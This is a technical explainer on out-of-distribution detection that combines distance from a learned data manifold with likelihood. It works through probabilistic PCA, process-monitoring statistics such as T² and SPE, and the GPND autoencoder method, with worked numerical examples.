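# Combining distance from the data manifold with likelihood to detect out-of-distribution inputs

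## What likelihood and distance from the manifold each measure

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution that produced a model's training data. A network trained to classify photographs of animals will also assign a photograph of a house number to one of its animal classes, often with high confidence. A detector in front of the network can reject such an input or pass it to a person. Researchers call inputs from the training distribution in-distribution, or inliers, and all others OOD, or outliers. Detectors usually have to learn from inliers alone, because nobody can collect examples of every kind of outlier in advance.

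*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which a scoring function gives each input a real number and a threshold on that number determines whether the input is classed as out-of-distribution (OOD). In this report, a high score always means OOD. Most comparisons of scores avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random inlier. An AUROC of 1 means that every outlier scores higher than every inlier, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, outliers tend to score lower than inliers.

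*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes two out-of-distribution scores that a generative model, which models how the data are distributed, can provide. Reconstruction error is a proxy for the input's distance from the surface on which the training data lie. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how improbable the input is under a learned density. An outlier can score high on one and in the normal range on the other.

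### Distance from the data manifold

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Picking those numbers at random gives static, and practically never a photograph. But small changes to a photograph, such as a little more light or a slight turn of the head, give other photographs. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross et al., 2024) uses considerations like these to support the manifold hypothesis, which is that data in D dimensions lie on or near a smooth surface M of lower dimension d, called the data manifold. The paper also cites studies that estimate d to be orders of magnitude smaller than D for common image collections.

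With M in hand, measuring distance would be simple. Find the point x̂ of M nearest to the input x, which is the projection of x, and take the length of x − x̂. In practice a network has to learn M from examples, and the standard tool is the autoencoder, a pair of networks. An encoder f compresses x into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and a decoder g expands the code back into a full input. Training adjusts both to make

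‖x − g(f(x))‖²

small on average over the training data. This quantity is the reconstruction error. Because everything has to pass through the short code, the pair cannot copy arbitrary inputs and ends up copying what the training data have in common.

Reconstruction error is a proxy for distance from M, but the two can differ because training constrains f and g only on M. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues illustrate a case where the decoder returns a point off M unchanged, so its reconstruction error is zero.

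### Density and likelihood

A probability density p gives the probability per unit of volume at each point. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an input x is −log p(x), so it is high where the density is low and negative where the density exceeds 1. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) points out that p must be integrated over a region to give a probability, so p(x) alone is not one.

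In many dimensions, a point can have a very high density and look nothing like the data, even when the density is exactly correct. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, recall the example of a standard Gaussian in D dimensions. Its density is highest at the centre, but nearly all of its samples land at a distance close to √D from the centre. For D = 3,072, the density at the centre is about e^1536 times the density at a typical sample, yet samples will practically never land near the centre.

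Normalizing flows are popular here because they give exact densities. A flow is an invertible network T that turns data into Gaussian noise of the same dimension. If q is the density of the noise and J is the matrix of derivatives of T at x, then

log p(x) = log q(T(x)) + log |det J|.

The term log q(T(x)) measures how probable the noise vector T(x) is. The determinant corrects for how much T stretches or squeezes volume around x.

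### Four kinds of point around a semicircle

*Out-of-distribution detection using normalizing flows on the data manifold* (Razavi, Mehmanchi and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy example to show why neither score is enough alone. The data lie along a semicircle in the plane, a one-dimensional manifold in a two-dimensional space, and some stretches of the curve hold more data than others. Of four marked points, A and D are inliers. C lies far from the curve but projects to a dense part of it, so the NLL along the curve is low and a detector that uses NLL alone accepts C. B lies close to the curve, in a stretch with little data. Its reconstruction error is nearly the same as D's, so a detector that uses distance alone cannot separate B from D.

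The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Razavi and colleagues. The semicircle has radius 1, and the angle from the top, in radians, gives the position along it. The data's angle follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.4, and the data also scatter by about 0.1 to either side of the curve. The example adds a point, E, to those marked in the original figure.

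| Point | Angle | Distance from the curve | Squared distance | NLL along the curve | Term that flags it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (near, dense) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | neither |
| D (near, dense) | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.50 | neither |
| B (near, sparse) | 1.4 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 6.13 | likelihood |
| C (far, dense) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | distance |
| E (far, sparse) | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 6.13 | both |

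Either term alone detects E. The case for combining them depends on whether outliers like B and C occur outside toy examples.

In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained an autoencoder only on handwritten zeros and found that it reconstructed some other digits better than at least 48% of the test zeros. They attribute this to those digits lying close to the learned manifold but far from the encoded training data on it.

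Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that this can happen at any distance. Their simplest case is principal component analysis, which fits a flat surface to the data. If the orthonormal columns of a matrix V give the directions of that surface, reconstruction takes a row vector x to xVVᵀ. Any vector a = cVᵀ is then reconstructed exactly, because VᵀV is the identity. Since c can be arbitrarily long, some points on the surface are arbitrarily far from every training example and still have a reconstruction error of zero. The same proof covers linear autoencoders, and Bouman and Heskes observed similar regions in small non-linear ones.

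*Anomaly scores for generative models* (Šmídl, Bím and Pevný, 2019) shows both failures in one trained model. The data follow a parabola with a little noise. Reconstruction error traced the parabola well, but it also accepted stretches of the curve where no data had appeared. The density of the latent code had the opposite fault. It was as high for some points well off the parabola as for points on it, because the encoder maps many inputs to the same code. Šmídl and colleagues believe that reconstruction error owes its good published results to luck, because the anomalies in those tests happened to avoid the parts of the manifold without data. They do not demonstrate this, but the parabola example makes the concern reasonable.

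### On-manifold density and ambient density

The NLL in the table measures likelihood along the curve, while that of an ordinary normalizing flow measures it in the whole plane. Papers often call both "likelihood", so the phrase "high likelihood but off the manifold" can describe two quite different situations.

Brehmer and Cranmer (2020), in *Flows for simultaneous manifold learning and density estimation*, keep them apart most clearly. Their model first projects an input onto the learned manifold. It then returns the reconstruction error and, as a separate number, the on-manifold density at the projection. If u is the latent code of x, r the density of the codes and G the matrix of derivatives of the decoder at u, the on-manifold density is

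r(u) · (det GᵀG)^(−1/2).

This formula depends on the input x only through its code. On the semicircle, every point straight above the top of the curve gets the same likelihood as the top, whether it is half a unit away or five hundred. C's high likelihood therefore follows from the formula itself, and better training would not lower it.

The ambient density is defined over all D dimensions and evaluated at x itself. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues explain that this density would not exist if the data lay exactly on M, because M has no volume and any ordinary density assigns it a probability of zero. Real data scatter around the manifold, and a flow fits a smeared-out version of it. Even on the manifold, the ambient density need not be proportional to the on-manifold density. Brehmer and Cranmer give the example of polar coordinates in the plane, where the radius is the coordinate along the manifold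 and the angle is the direction off it. Along the line where the angle is zero, the ambient density contains a factor of 1 over the radius that the on-manifold density lacks, because a small range of angles covers more area at a larger radius.

An accurate ambient density should be low off the manifold. If the data scatter around the semicircle with a standard deviation of 0.1, C lies five standard deviations away, and the true density there is hundreds of thousands of times lower than at A. If trained models were this accurate, the ambient NLL would already reflect distance from the manifold, and a separate distance term would be largely redundant.

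Trained density models, however, often give OOD inputs a higher ambient density than their own training data, a finding known as the likelihood paradox. Nalisnick and colleagues reported it in 2018, after training Glow, a normalizing flow for images, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They compared its NLL on new CIFAR-10 images with its NLL on SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View. In bits per dimension (the NLL in base 2, divided by D), the CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and the SVHN images 2.389, so the model gave the unfamiliar images a much higher likelihood. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods had shifted upwards, so the difference was not due to a few odd images. Two other kinds of generative model, a variational autoencoder and PixelCNN, which models images pixel by pixel, showed the same behaviour. But a Glow trained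 on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

Newer models have the same problem. Bomatter and colleagues used flow matching, the current method, to train a continuous normalizing flow, which moves data to noise along smooth paths. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the outliers, its likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.105, meaning that the house number got the higher likelihood in roughly nine out of ten pairs. With the roles exchanged, the AUROC was 0.980. The problem also occurs outside images. In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) report it in models for speech synthesis. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) call it a paradox because the same models never generate such outliers. Their explanation is that the high density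 covers a region of low intrinsic dimension and negligible volume.

Part of the trouble shows up in an identity that Anthony Caterini and Gabriel Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022 and from which Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start. Let inliers come from a distribution P and outliers from Q, and let R be the model, with density p. Then

E_P[log p(x)] − E_Q[log p(x)] = KL(Q‖R) − KL(P‖R) + H(Q) − H(P).

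H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how badly the model R fits P or Q. A likelihood-based detector needs the left side to be positive. If the outliers vary much less than the inliers, as images of house numbers do compared with photographs of animals and vehicles, H(Q) − H(P) is a large negative number, and the left side can be positive only if KL(Q‖R) is even larger in magnitude. Training reduces KL(P‖R) but uses no data from Q.

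Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding Gaussian noise to the house-number images before scoring them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC rose to nearly 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01. So the ambient density of such a flow falls steeply when fine noise moves an image away from the data, but it stays high for a clean image of the wrong subject.

The distance term adds information that an on-manifold NLL leaves out by design. When combined with an ambient NLL, it may also have to outweigh a likelihood that is higher for out-of-distribution inputs than for in-distribution ones. In the 2018 experiment, the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension over 3,072 dimensions comes to about 2,290 nats (units of the natural logarithm). A distance term would have to add that much more to the score of the average house number image than to that of the average CIFAR-10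 image just to make the two equal. The distinction also matters for reading Razavi and colleagues, whose semicircle shows the density along the curve, while their score for images uses the ambient NLL of a flow.

### The combined score

In its simplest form the combined score is a weighted sum:

score(x) = NLL(x) + λ × distance(x).

The distance is usually the squared reconstruction error, and the weight λ converts it into the units of the NLL. How well the sum works depends on λ. On the semicircle, with the NLL taken along the curve, λ = 1 gives C a score of 0.25, below the inlier D's 0.51, so C passes as an inlier. With λ = 50, C scores 12.5 and B scores 6.25, while A and D stay below 1. With λ = 5,000, the distance outweighs the likelihood. B scores 18.6, but an inlier 0.1 away from the top of the curve, an ordinary amount of scatter, scores 50.

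The sum cannot separate an outlier from the inliers if both of its terms are low, whatever the value of λ. Such outliers are a practical concern, because Bouman and Heskes conclude from their experiments that distances and densities among latent codes do not always reveal the anomalies that an autoencoder reconstructs well. An ambient NLL may also be so much lower for outliers than for inliers that the difference in distance cannot offset it, unless λ is so large that the score is effectively distance alone.

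## Why the two terms add when the manifold is flat

For data that scatter around a flat manifold with Gaussian noise, λ needs no tuning. The NLL of such data is the sum of a likelihood term and a multiple of the squared distance, and the noise variance determines that multiple.

### Splitting the log-density

Take a flat surface of dimension d in a space of D dimensions, such as a line in the plane. Each input is a point on the surface plus noise:

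x = μ + Wz + ε.

Here μ is the mean of the data, z is a list of d independent standard normal numbers, and the D × d matrix W turns z into a position on the surface. The noise ε is Gaussian with the same variance σ² in every direction. Then x is Gaussian too, with mean μ and covariance matrix C = WWᵀ + σ²I, and its NLL is

−log p(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(x − μ) + ½ log det C + (D/2) log 2π.

Now rotate the axes to point along the eigenvectors of C. Then d of them lie in the surface and the other D − d stick out of it at right angles. Let y₁, …, y_D be the coordinates of x − μ on these axes. Within the surface the data have variances v₁, …, v_d, all larger than σ². On each remaining axis the variance is just σ², because only noise moves the data that way. In these coordinates C is diagonal, so C⁻¹ simply divides each squared coordinate by its variance:

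(x − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(x − μ) = (y₁²/v₁ + … + y_d²/v_d) + (y_{d+1}² + … + y_D²)/σ².

The second bracket is the squared length of the part of x that sticks out of the surface, which is ‖x − x̂‖², with x̂ the projection of x. Therefore

−log p(x) = ½ (y₁²/v₁ + … + y_d²/v_d) + ‖x − x̂‖²/(2σ²) + constant.

The constant, ½ (log v₁ + … + log v_d) + ½ (D − d) log σ² + (D/2) log 2π, is the same for every input, so it cannot change a ranking. The first bracket is the squared Mahalanobis distance inside the surface, which is the squared distance from the mean with each direction measured in its own standard deviations. Half of it is the likelihood term, and the squared reconstruction error is added to it with weight λ = 1/(2σ²).

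The left side of this equation is the ambient NLL, and the likelihood term on the right depends on x only through its projection onto the manifold. So for flat data, the ambient NLL equals an on-manifold NLL plus the weighted distance. A detector that adds reconstruction error to the ambient NLL of a perfect flow would therefore count the distance twice.

### A line in the plane

Suppose the data are spread along the horizontal axis with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and scattered vertically around it with standard deviation 0.1. Then v₁ = 4, σ² = 0.01 and λ = 1/(2 × 0.01) = 50.

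| Point | Likelihood term | Squared distance | Score with λ = 50 | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.1), an ordinary inlier | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.51 |
| (0, 0.5), off the line | 0 | 0.25 | 12.5 | 0.25 |
| (6, 0), far along the line | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

In two dimensions with the correct weight, the share of inliers that score above s is e^(−s). The point (0, 0.5) scores 12.5, a score that fewer than one inlier in 200,000 reaches, so it is clearly an outlier. With λ = 1 the same point scores only 0.25 and nearly half of all inliers score higher, so it passes as an inlier, as C did on the semicircle.

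The point (6, 0) is a borderline case. It lies three standard deviations from the mean along the line, a distance that only 0.27% of inliers exceed. But its combined score is 4.5, which about 1.1% of inliers exceed, so it falls just below 4.61, the threshold that accepts 99% of inliers. The second term adds its own ordinary variation to the score, so a point that is extreme in one respect looks a little less extreme overall.

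### Distance in and from feature space

In computer vision, this sum came from work on face detection. Earlier detectors fitted the flat surface with principal component analysis (PCA), which takes the directions in which the training images vary most, and scored each image patch by its residual alone. Moghaddam and Pentland (1995), in *Probabilistic Visual Learning for Object Detection*, called this residual the distance from feature space (DFFS) and showed that it accounts for only one factor of the probability density. The other factor depends on where the projection falls among the training data, measured by what they called the distance in feature space (DIFS). Their journal version, *Probabilistic Visual Learning for Object Representation* (1997), presents the same approach to density estimation.

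Their estimate of the squared Mahalanobis distance in the full space is

y₁²/v₁ + … + y_d²/v_d + ‖x − x̂‖²/ρ,

which is twice the score above with ρ in the place of σ². Here the variances v_{d+1}, …, v_D of the discarded directions may all differ, and one number ρ has to stand in for them. Moghaddam and Pentland chose the ρ that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true density and the estimate:

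J(ρ) = ½ Σ (v_i/ρ − 1 + log(ρ/v_i)), summed over i = d + 1, …, D.

Setting the derivative to zero gives ρ = (v_{d+1} + … + v_D)/(D − d), the average of the discarded variances. This choice also makes the estimated Mahalanobis distance correct on average.

They tested the idea by locating the left eye in about 7,000 photographs of faces, using a five-dimensional subspace. The full likelihood gave a better trade-off between detections and false alarms than DFFS alone. At a 95% detection rate, it raised nearly a hundred times fewer false alarms than matching against an average eye. This supports including both terms, although the outliers in this task were mostly other parts of a face.

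Tipping and Bishop, in *Probabilistic principal component analysis* (1999), started from the other end. Ordinary PCA is a geometric procedure without a probability model, and they asked which model would make it a maximum-likelihood estimate. The answer is the one at the start of this section, x = μ + Wz + ε with equal noise in all directions. They proved that the likelihood is highest when the columns of W span the leading eigenvectors of the sample covariance matrix and

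σ² = (v_{d+1} + … + v_D)/(D − d),

where the v_i are now the sample variances. This is Moghaddam and Pentland's ρ again, which Tipping and Bishop describe as the variance lost in the projection, averaged over the lost dimensions. As σ² approaches zero their model turns into ordinary PCA, and its density ceases to exist. The weight 1/(2σ²) then grows without limit, because when data lie exactly on a surface any departure from it, however small, is impossible.

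The average is simple to compute but tends to be too low when there are few samples. Passemier, Li and Yao (2013), in *On estimation of the noise variance in high-dimensional probabilistic principal component analysis*, simulated 100 samples in 150 dimensions with a true σ² of 3 and got 2.84 on average. That error would make the weight about 6% too large.

### T², squared prediction error and the combined index

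Engineers who monitor chemical plants have long used the same two quantities. They fit PCA to sensor readings from normal operation, then compute both quantities for every new reading. Hotelling's T² is the squared Mahalanobis distance within the PCA subspace. The squared prediction error (SPE), also called Q, is the squared residual. A high SPE means that the sensors no longer vary together in the usual way, for instance because one of them is faulty. A high T² with a normal SPE means that the sensors still vary together as usual but the plant is unusually far from its average state.

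Each statistic has a control limit, which normal readings exceed with a small chosen probability α. *Reconstruction-based fault identification using a combined index* (Yue and Qin, 2001) divides each of the two statistics by its limit and adds the results to get a combined statistic, φ. *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* (Alcala and Qin, 2008) gives all three statistics and their limits. In the table, χ²_α(k) is the value that a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α, θ₁ is the sum of the discarded variances, and θ₂ is the sum of their squares.

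| Index | Formula | Control limit |
|---|---|---|
| T² | y₁²/v₁ + … + y_d²/v_d | τ² = χ²_α(d) |
| SPE | ‖x − x̂‖² | δ² = g χ²_α(h), with g = θ₂/θ₁ and h = θ₁²/θ₂ |
| φ | T²/τ² + SPE/δ² | ζ² = g′ χ²_α(h′) |

The constants for φ are

g′ = (d/τ⁴ + θ₂/δ⁴) / (d/τ² + θ₁/δ²) and h′ = (d/τ² + θ₁/δ²)² / (d/τ⁴ + θ₂/δ⁴).

Both g and h serve to match the mean and variance of a scaled chi-squared variable to those of the index. Some software uses a different approximation for SPE. SAS's *The MVPMONITOR Procedure* computes

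θ₁ [1 + z√(2θ₂h₀²)/θ₁ + θ₂h₀(h₀ − 1)/θ₁²]^(1/h₀), with h₀ = 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²),

where z is a percentile of the standard normal distribution and θ₃ is the sum of the cubes. In practice the two are close: for the line in the plane, with 1% of normal readings above the limit, the first formula gives 0.0663 and the second 0.0658. When PCA has only n samples to learn from, the limit for T² also has to allow for errors in the estimated variances, and d(n − 1)/(n − d) times a percentile of the F distribution replaces χ²_α(d).

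For the line in the plane, φ ranks points exactly as the log-density does, because one direction lies in the surface and one outside it. In general the two rankings differ. If the noise is equal in all discarded directions, δ² is σ²χ²_α(D − d), and the weight of the distance relative to T² is χ²_α(d)/χ²_α(D − d) times as large in φ as in the log-density. This factor is small when there are far more discarded directions than retained ones.

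With D = 3,072, as for a small colour image, and d = 30, the distance term of the log-density averages 1,521 among inliers, with a standard deviation of 39, purely from noise in 3,042 directions. The likelihood term averages 15, with a standard deviation of 3.9. An outlier on the manifold with a likelihood term of 45 is almost eight standard deviations from the mean on that term, but it raises the sum by less than one standard deviation. This weighting gives the correct density, but noise in the distance term makes the outlier hard to detect. With α = 1%, φ reduces the relative weight of the distance about 63-fold, and the same outlier is nearly eight standard deviations from the mean. However, φ is less sensitive to outliers off the manifold. One whose distance term is eight standard deviations too high moves φ by only about 1.3 standard deviations.

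Alcala and Qin compared the indices on 2,000 simulated faults in a system of six sensors driven by three underlying variables. Each fault added an error of random size to one sensor. SPE detected 78.4% of the faults, T² 25.7% and φ 76.5%. A fault in a single sensor mostly breaks the correlations among sensors, so SPE had the advantage, and including T² lowered φ's detection rate by about two percentage points. T² would have the advantage for faults that move the plant along its usual pattern of variation. φ is therefore useful to people who do not know which sort of fault to expect.

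Many monitoring systems keep the two statistics separate and raise an alarm when either exceeds its own limit. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025) does this for whole curves instead of single readings, and halves the permitted false-alarm rate for each chart to keep the total within bounds. In *OperAItor* (2026), where AI agents operate a simulated chemical process, a PCA monitor calls on an agent when T² or Q exceeds its 99th-percentile limit. Separate limits accept a different region from a limit on the sum. For the line in the plane, with 1% false alarms in total, separate limits catch (6, 0) but not (5, 0.25), while the sum catches only the second point, which is moderately unusual in both respects.

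### The assumptions

The two terms add because the two parts are independent, so their densities multiply and their log-densities add. The part inside the surface need not be Gaussian. Moghaddam and Pentland replaced it with a mixture of Gaussians for data that form several clusters, and kept the residual term unchanged. But the noise must have the same distribution everywhere on the surface. If data scattered by 0.1 around the middle of the line and by 0.5 near its ends, an offset of 0.5 would be typical near the ends but very unlikely in the middle, and no single λ would suit both.

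The noise must also be equal in all directions off the surface. Suppose there are two such directions, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.01. Their average variance is 0.00505, which gives a weight of 99. An input displaced by 0.1 in the quieter direction is ten standard deviations out and should add 50 to the score, but it adds only 0.99. The averaged variance is optimal only among scores that treat all the discarded directions alike. Factor analysis, an older model related to probabilistic PCA, gives each measured variable its own noise variance, but Tipping and Bishop note that it then has to be fitted iteratively and generally finds a different subspace from PCA.

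Finally, the derivation relies on the manifold being flat. On a curved manifold, the density also depends on how much the decoder stretches volume at each point, so a term that is constant here would vary from input to input.

### Choosing the wrong dimension

The derivation also assumes that d is known, but in practice someone has to choose it. For example, if three-dimensional data have standard deviations of 2, 1 and 0.1 along the three axes, the true surface is a plane and d = 2. The point (0, 0, 0.5) lies off the plane, and (0, 3, 0) lies in it but far from the mean. The table gives each term's contribution to the score when σ² is the average discarded variance.

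| Chosen d | Weight | (0, 0, 0.5): likelihood | (0, 0, 0.5): distance | (0, 3, 0): likelihood | (0, 3, 0): distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 3 | none | 12.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

If d is too small, the model treats a direction in which the data vary widely as noise. This raises σ² from 0.01 to 0.505, which sharply reduces the weight on the distance term, so the detector accepts the point off the plane as an inlier. Variation within the plane now dominates the distance term. If d is too large, the distance term omits the extra direction, but the likelihood term includes exactly the same contribution, so the sum does not change. A detector that used distance alone would then miss (0, 0, 0.5).

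So if the variances are exact, the combined score still works when d is too large, but not when it is too small. When the variances are estimated from data, too large a d can also make it worse, because each additional direction adds parameters to estimate and small variances appear in a denominator. Tipping and Bishop fitted models of different dimension to 18 measurements on each of 38 viruses and estimated the NLL per example on new data. It was 16.8 for d = 1, 14.8 for d = 2, 15.6 for d = 3, and 3,193.5 for a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, which is equivalent to d = 17.

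Tamura and Tsujita, in *A Study on the Selection of Model Dimensions and Sensitivity*, found the same shift in sensitivity between the terms in a simulated chemical plant with 16 sensors. For random noise in one pressure sensor, Q was most sensitive with 13 components and T² with 14. They attribute the switch to a component that points roughly in the direction of the fault, because including it in the model moves the fault from the residual into the subspace. Standard rules for choosing the number of components gave little help, since four of them recommended 2, 3, 5 and 8 for the same data. Keeping nearly all the components was not a simple solution either, because several models with many components raised false alarms on about 40% of 10,000 readings from normal operation, instead of the intended 5%. The limits had to be two to three times higher to bring the rate back down.

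A single flat surface can also need too many dimensions because the data are not flat. Pröll and Hegenbart (2026), in *One Subspace Is Not Enough*, look for defects in photographs of industrial products, using features that a pretrained network computes for each patch of an image. One subspace needed about 940 directions to cover 99% of the variance of normal patches. After they grouped similar patches into up to 128 clusters and gave each cluster its own subspace, the median subspace needed about 312. When the single subspace keeps a direction to fit one part of a product, defects elsewhere that lie along that direction add nothing to the reconstruction error. Scoring each patch by its distance to the best-fitting local subspace raised the AUROC for whole images by 0.012 to 0.018 with one of their two networks.

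Pröll and Hegenbart's score contains no Mahalanobis term, so only the part of a patch that the subspace cannot reconstruct counts as evidence of a defect. The residual variance still matters with their other network, where they add up the distances from three layers. They divide each distance by its layer's residual variance so that no single layer dominates the sum. Because they learn from only one to four normal images per product, some clusters contain too few patches to estimate σ² reliably, so they pool the variance over all clusters.

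## Curved manifolds learned by autoencoders

A decoder that produces a curved surface usually stretches some parts of the surface more than others, so the sum used for flat data needs an extra term, the logarithm of a volume factor.

### The volume factor

Let g be the decoder, u the code of an input x, and x̂ = g(u) its reconstruction. Close to u the surface is almost flat, so a small step δ in the code moves the output by about Gδ, where G is the D × d matrix of derivatives of g at u. Unlike the square matrix of a normalizing flow, G has no determinant, but it does have a singular value decomposition,

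G = USVᵀ.

The columns of V are d perpendicular directions in code space. The columns of U are d perpendicular directions in input space, all tangent to the surface at x̂. S is a diagonal matrix of the singular values s₁, …, s_d. A short step of length h along the first column of V becomes a step of length s₁h along the first column of U, and the other columns correspond in the same way.

Now take a tiny cube of codes around u, with sides of length h along the columns of V. The decoder turns it into a box on the surface with sides s₁h, …, s_d h, so the volume changes from h^d to s₁s₂…s_d h^d. If r is the density of the codes, the cube holds a probability of r(u)h^d, and the box must hold the same probability. Dividing by the volume of the box gives the on-manifold density,

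r(u) / (s₁s₂…s_d).

Because GᵀG = VS²Vᵀ, the product of the singular values is the square root of det GᵀG, so this is Brehmer and Cranmer's formula in another form.

The remaining D − d directions are normal to the surface, meaning at right angles to it. If the data scatter in those directions with Gaussian noise of variance σ², independently of their position on the surface, the two densities multiply and the score becomes

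score(x) = −log r(u) + (log s₁ + … + log s_d) + ‖x − x̂‖²/(2σ²) + constant.

With a linear decoder, the middle term is constant. On a curved manifold, the formula is an approximation that works when the noise is small compared with the manifold's radius of curvature.

### What happens without it

Suppose the positions of the data along a curve form two equal clusters, centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Several of the methods below train the encoder to produce codes with a standard normal distribution. The encoder then has to map one cluster to negative codes and the other to positive codes. This maps the empty gap between the clusters to codes around 0, where the normal density is highest.

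| Position on the curve | Code u | Latent NLL, −log r(u) | Log of the stretch | On-manifold NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (centre of a cluster) | 0.67 | 1.15 | −0.92 | 0.23 |
| 0 (middle of the gap) | 0 | 0.92 | 6.61 | 7.53 |

A detector that uses the latent density alone ranks a point in the gap as more ordinary than the centre of a cluster. The decoder has to stretch a very small range of codes across the whole gap, by a factor of about 745 in the middle, and only the volume factor accounts for this stretching.

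An encoder could also map the data on the earlier semicircle to codes spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and still reconstruct the curve perfectly. Every point on the curve would then have a latent NLL of 0, and B's on-manifold NLL of 6.13 would come entirely from the volume factor. Training on reconstruction error would not favor this encoder over others that reconstruct the curve equally well, so without the volume factor the likelihood term depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

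### Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection

*Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Adversarial Autoencoders* (Pidhorskyi, Almohsen and colleagues, 2018) presents GPND, an image detector built on this factorisation. GPND uses an adversarial autoencoder, in which networks called discriminators learn to tell two sets of examples apart while the autoencoder learns to make them indistinguishable. One discriminator compares the codes with samples from a standard normal distribution. The other compares images decoded from random codes with real images, because an autoencoder trained with only a pixel-by-pixel loss tends to produce blurry images that lie off the data manifold.

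GPND scores an input x in five steps:

1. Encode x to get u, decode u to get x̂, and compute the derivatives G numerically.
2. Decompose G to find the singular values and the directions tangent and normal to the surface.
3. Compute the on-manifold density r(u)/(s₁…s_d). Here r is a generalised Gaussian, a bell curve with an adjustable shape, which the authors fit to the codes of the training images.
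4. Take the length ρ of the part of x − x̂ that is normal to the surface, and look up in a histogram how common that length is among the training images.
5. Convert that frequency into a density, multiply it by the density from step 3, and call x an outlier if the product is below a threshold.

The conversion in step 5 is needed because many different displacements have the same length. GPND treats them all as equally likely and spreads the probability over a sphere of radius ρ. With n = D − d normal directions and q(ρ) for the density of lengths in the histogram, the density of the residual is

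q(ρ) · Γ(n/2) / (2π^(n/2) ρ^(n−1)),

where Γ is the gamma function and the fraction is one over the surface area of the sphere. (The original paper has ρⁿ in the denominator. The exponent n − 1 is the correct one, and the authors use it in their later version.)

If the noise is Gaussian, q(ρ) is proportional to ρ^(n−1) times e^(−ρ²/(2σ²)). The powers of ρ cancel, leaving the squared distance with weight 1/(2σ²). So the histogram replaces the assumption of Gaussian noise and removes the need to choose λ. GPND still assumes that the noise is equal in all normal directions and has the same distribution everywhere on the surface.

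The power of ρ also makes the score very sensitive to the residual's length. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels and a code of 16 numbers, n is 768, so a residual that is 10% longer adds 767 × log 1.1, or about 73, to the score through the sphere term alone. If the 16 numbers are standard normal, the latent NLL has a standard deviation of only 2.8 among inliers. This sensitivity would matter little if the residuals were Gaussian noise in 768 directions, because their length would be nearly constant, but the residuals of real images can vary in length by far more than a few percent. The distance term may then outweigh the latent density, much as it did for flat data with many discarded directions.

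### GPND on handwritten digits

The main test used MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. Pidhorskyi and colleagues trained a model on one digit at a time and used the other nine as outliers, which made up between 10% and 50% of the test images. They used 60% of each class for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over five splits. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with inliers as the positive class. The results in the table are for tests where 50% of the images were outliers.

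| Model and score | F1 | AUROC | Outliers accepted when 95% of inliers are accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder, reconstruction error | 0.756 | 0.928 | 23.7% |
| Adversarial autoencoder without the image discriminator, full score | 0.902 | 0.953 | 18.6% |
| Variational autoencoder, full score | 0.905 | 0.959 | 17.0% |
| GPND | 0.939 | 0.980 | 8.9% |

The gap in F1 exaggerates GPND's advantage over a plain autoencoder. On a test set with equal numbers of inliers and outliers, a plain autoencoder that accepts 95% of the inliers and 23.7% of the outliers has an F1 of 1.9/(1.9 + 0.237 + 0.05), or about 0.87. A threshold chosen to maximise F1 should do at least that well, yet the reported value is 0.756. The same calculation for GPND gives 0.93, close to the reported 0.939. The AUROCs are a safer comparison because they do not depend on a threshold.

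Only part of the improvement in AUROC from 0.928 to 0.980 can come from the score. The versions with the full score but simpler training reach 0.953 and 0.959, and the image discriminator accounts for the rest. Even the gain from 0.928 to these values does not isolate the effect of the score, because the networks also differ.

In a separate ablation, Pidhorskyi and colleagues kept the network fixed and removed parts of the score. They compared the complete product with the on-manifold density alone, the residual density alone, and the latent density alone, which is the on-manifold density without the volume factor. They found that the volume factor was essential to the on-manifold part, as the two-cluster example would suggest, and concluded that every component of the model was needed.

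They chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on validation data containing outliers. They chose the code size the same way, although sizes from 16 to 64 performed about equally well. The threshold can't be set this way when only inliers are available, so the F1 scores are optimistic for that situation. The plain autoencoder went through the same pipeline, which makes its low F1 harder to explain.

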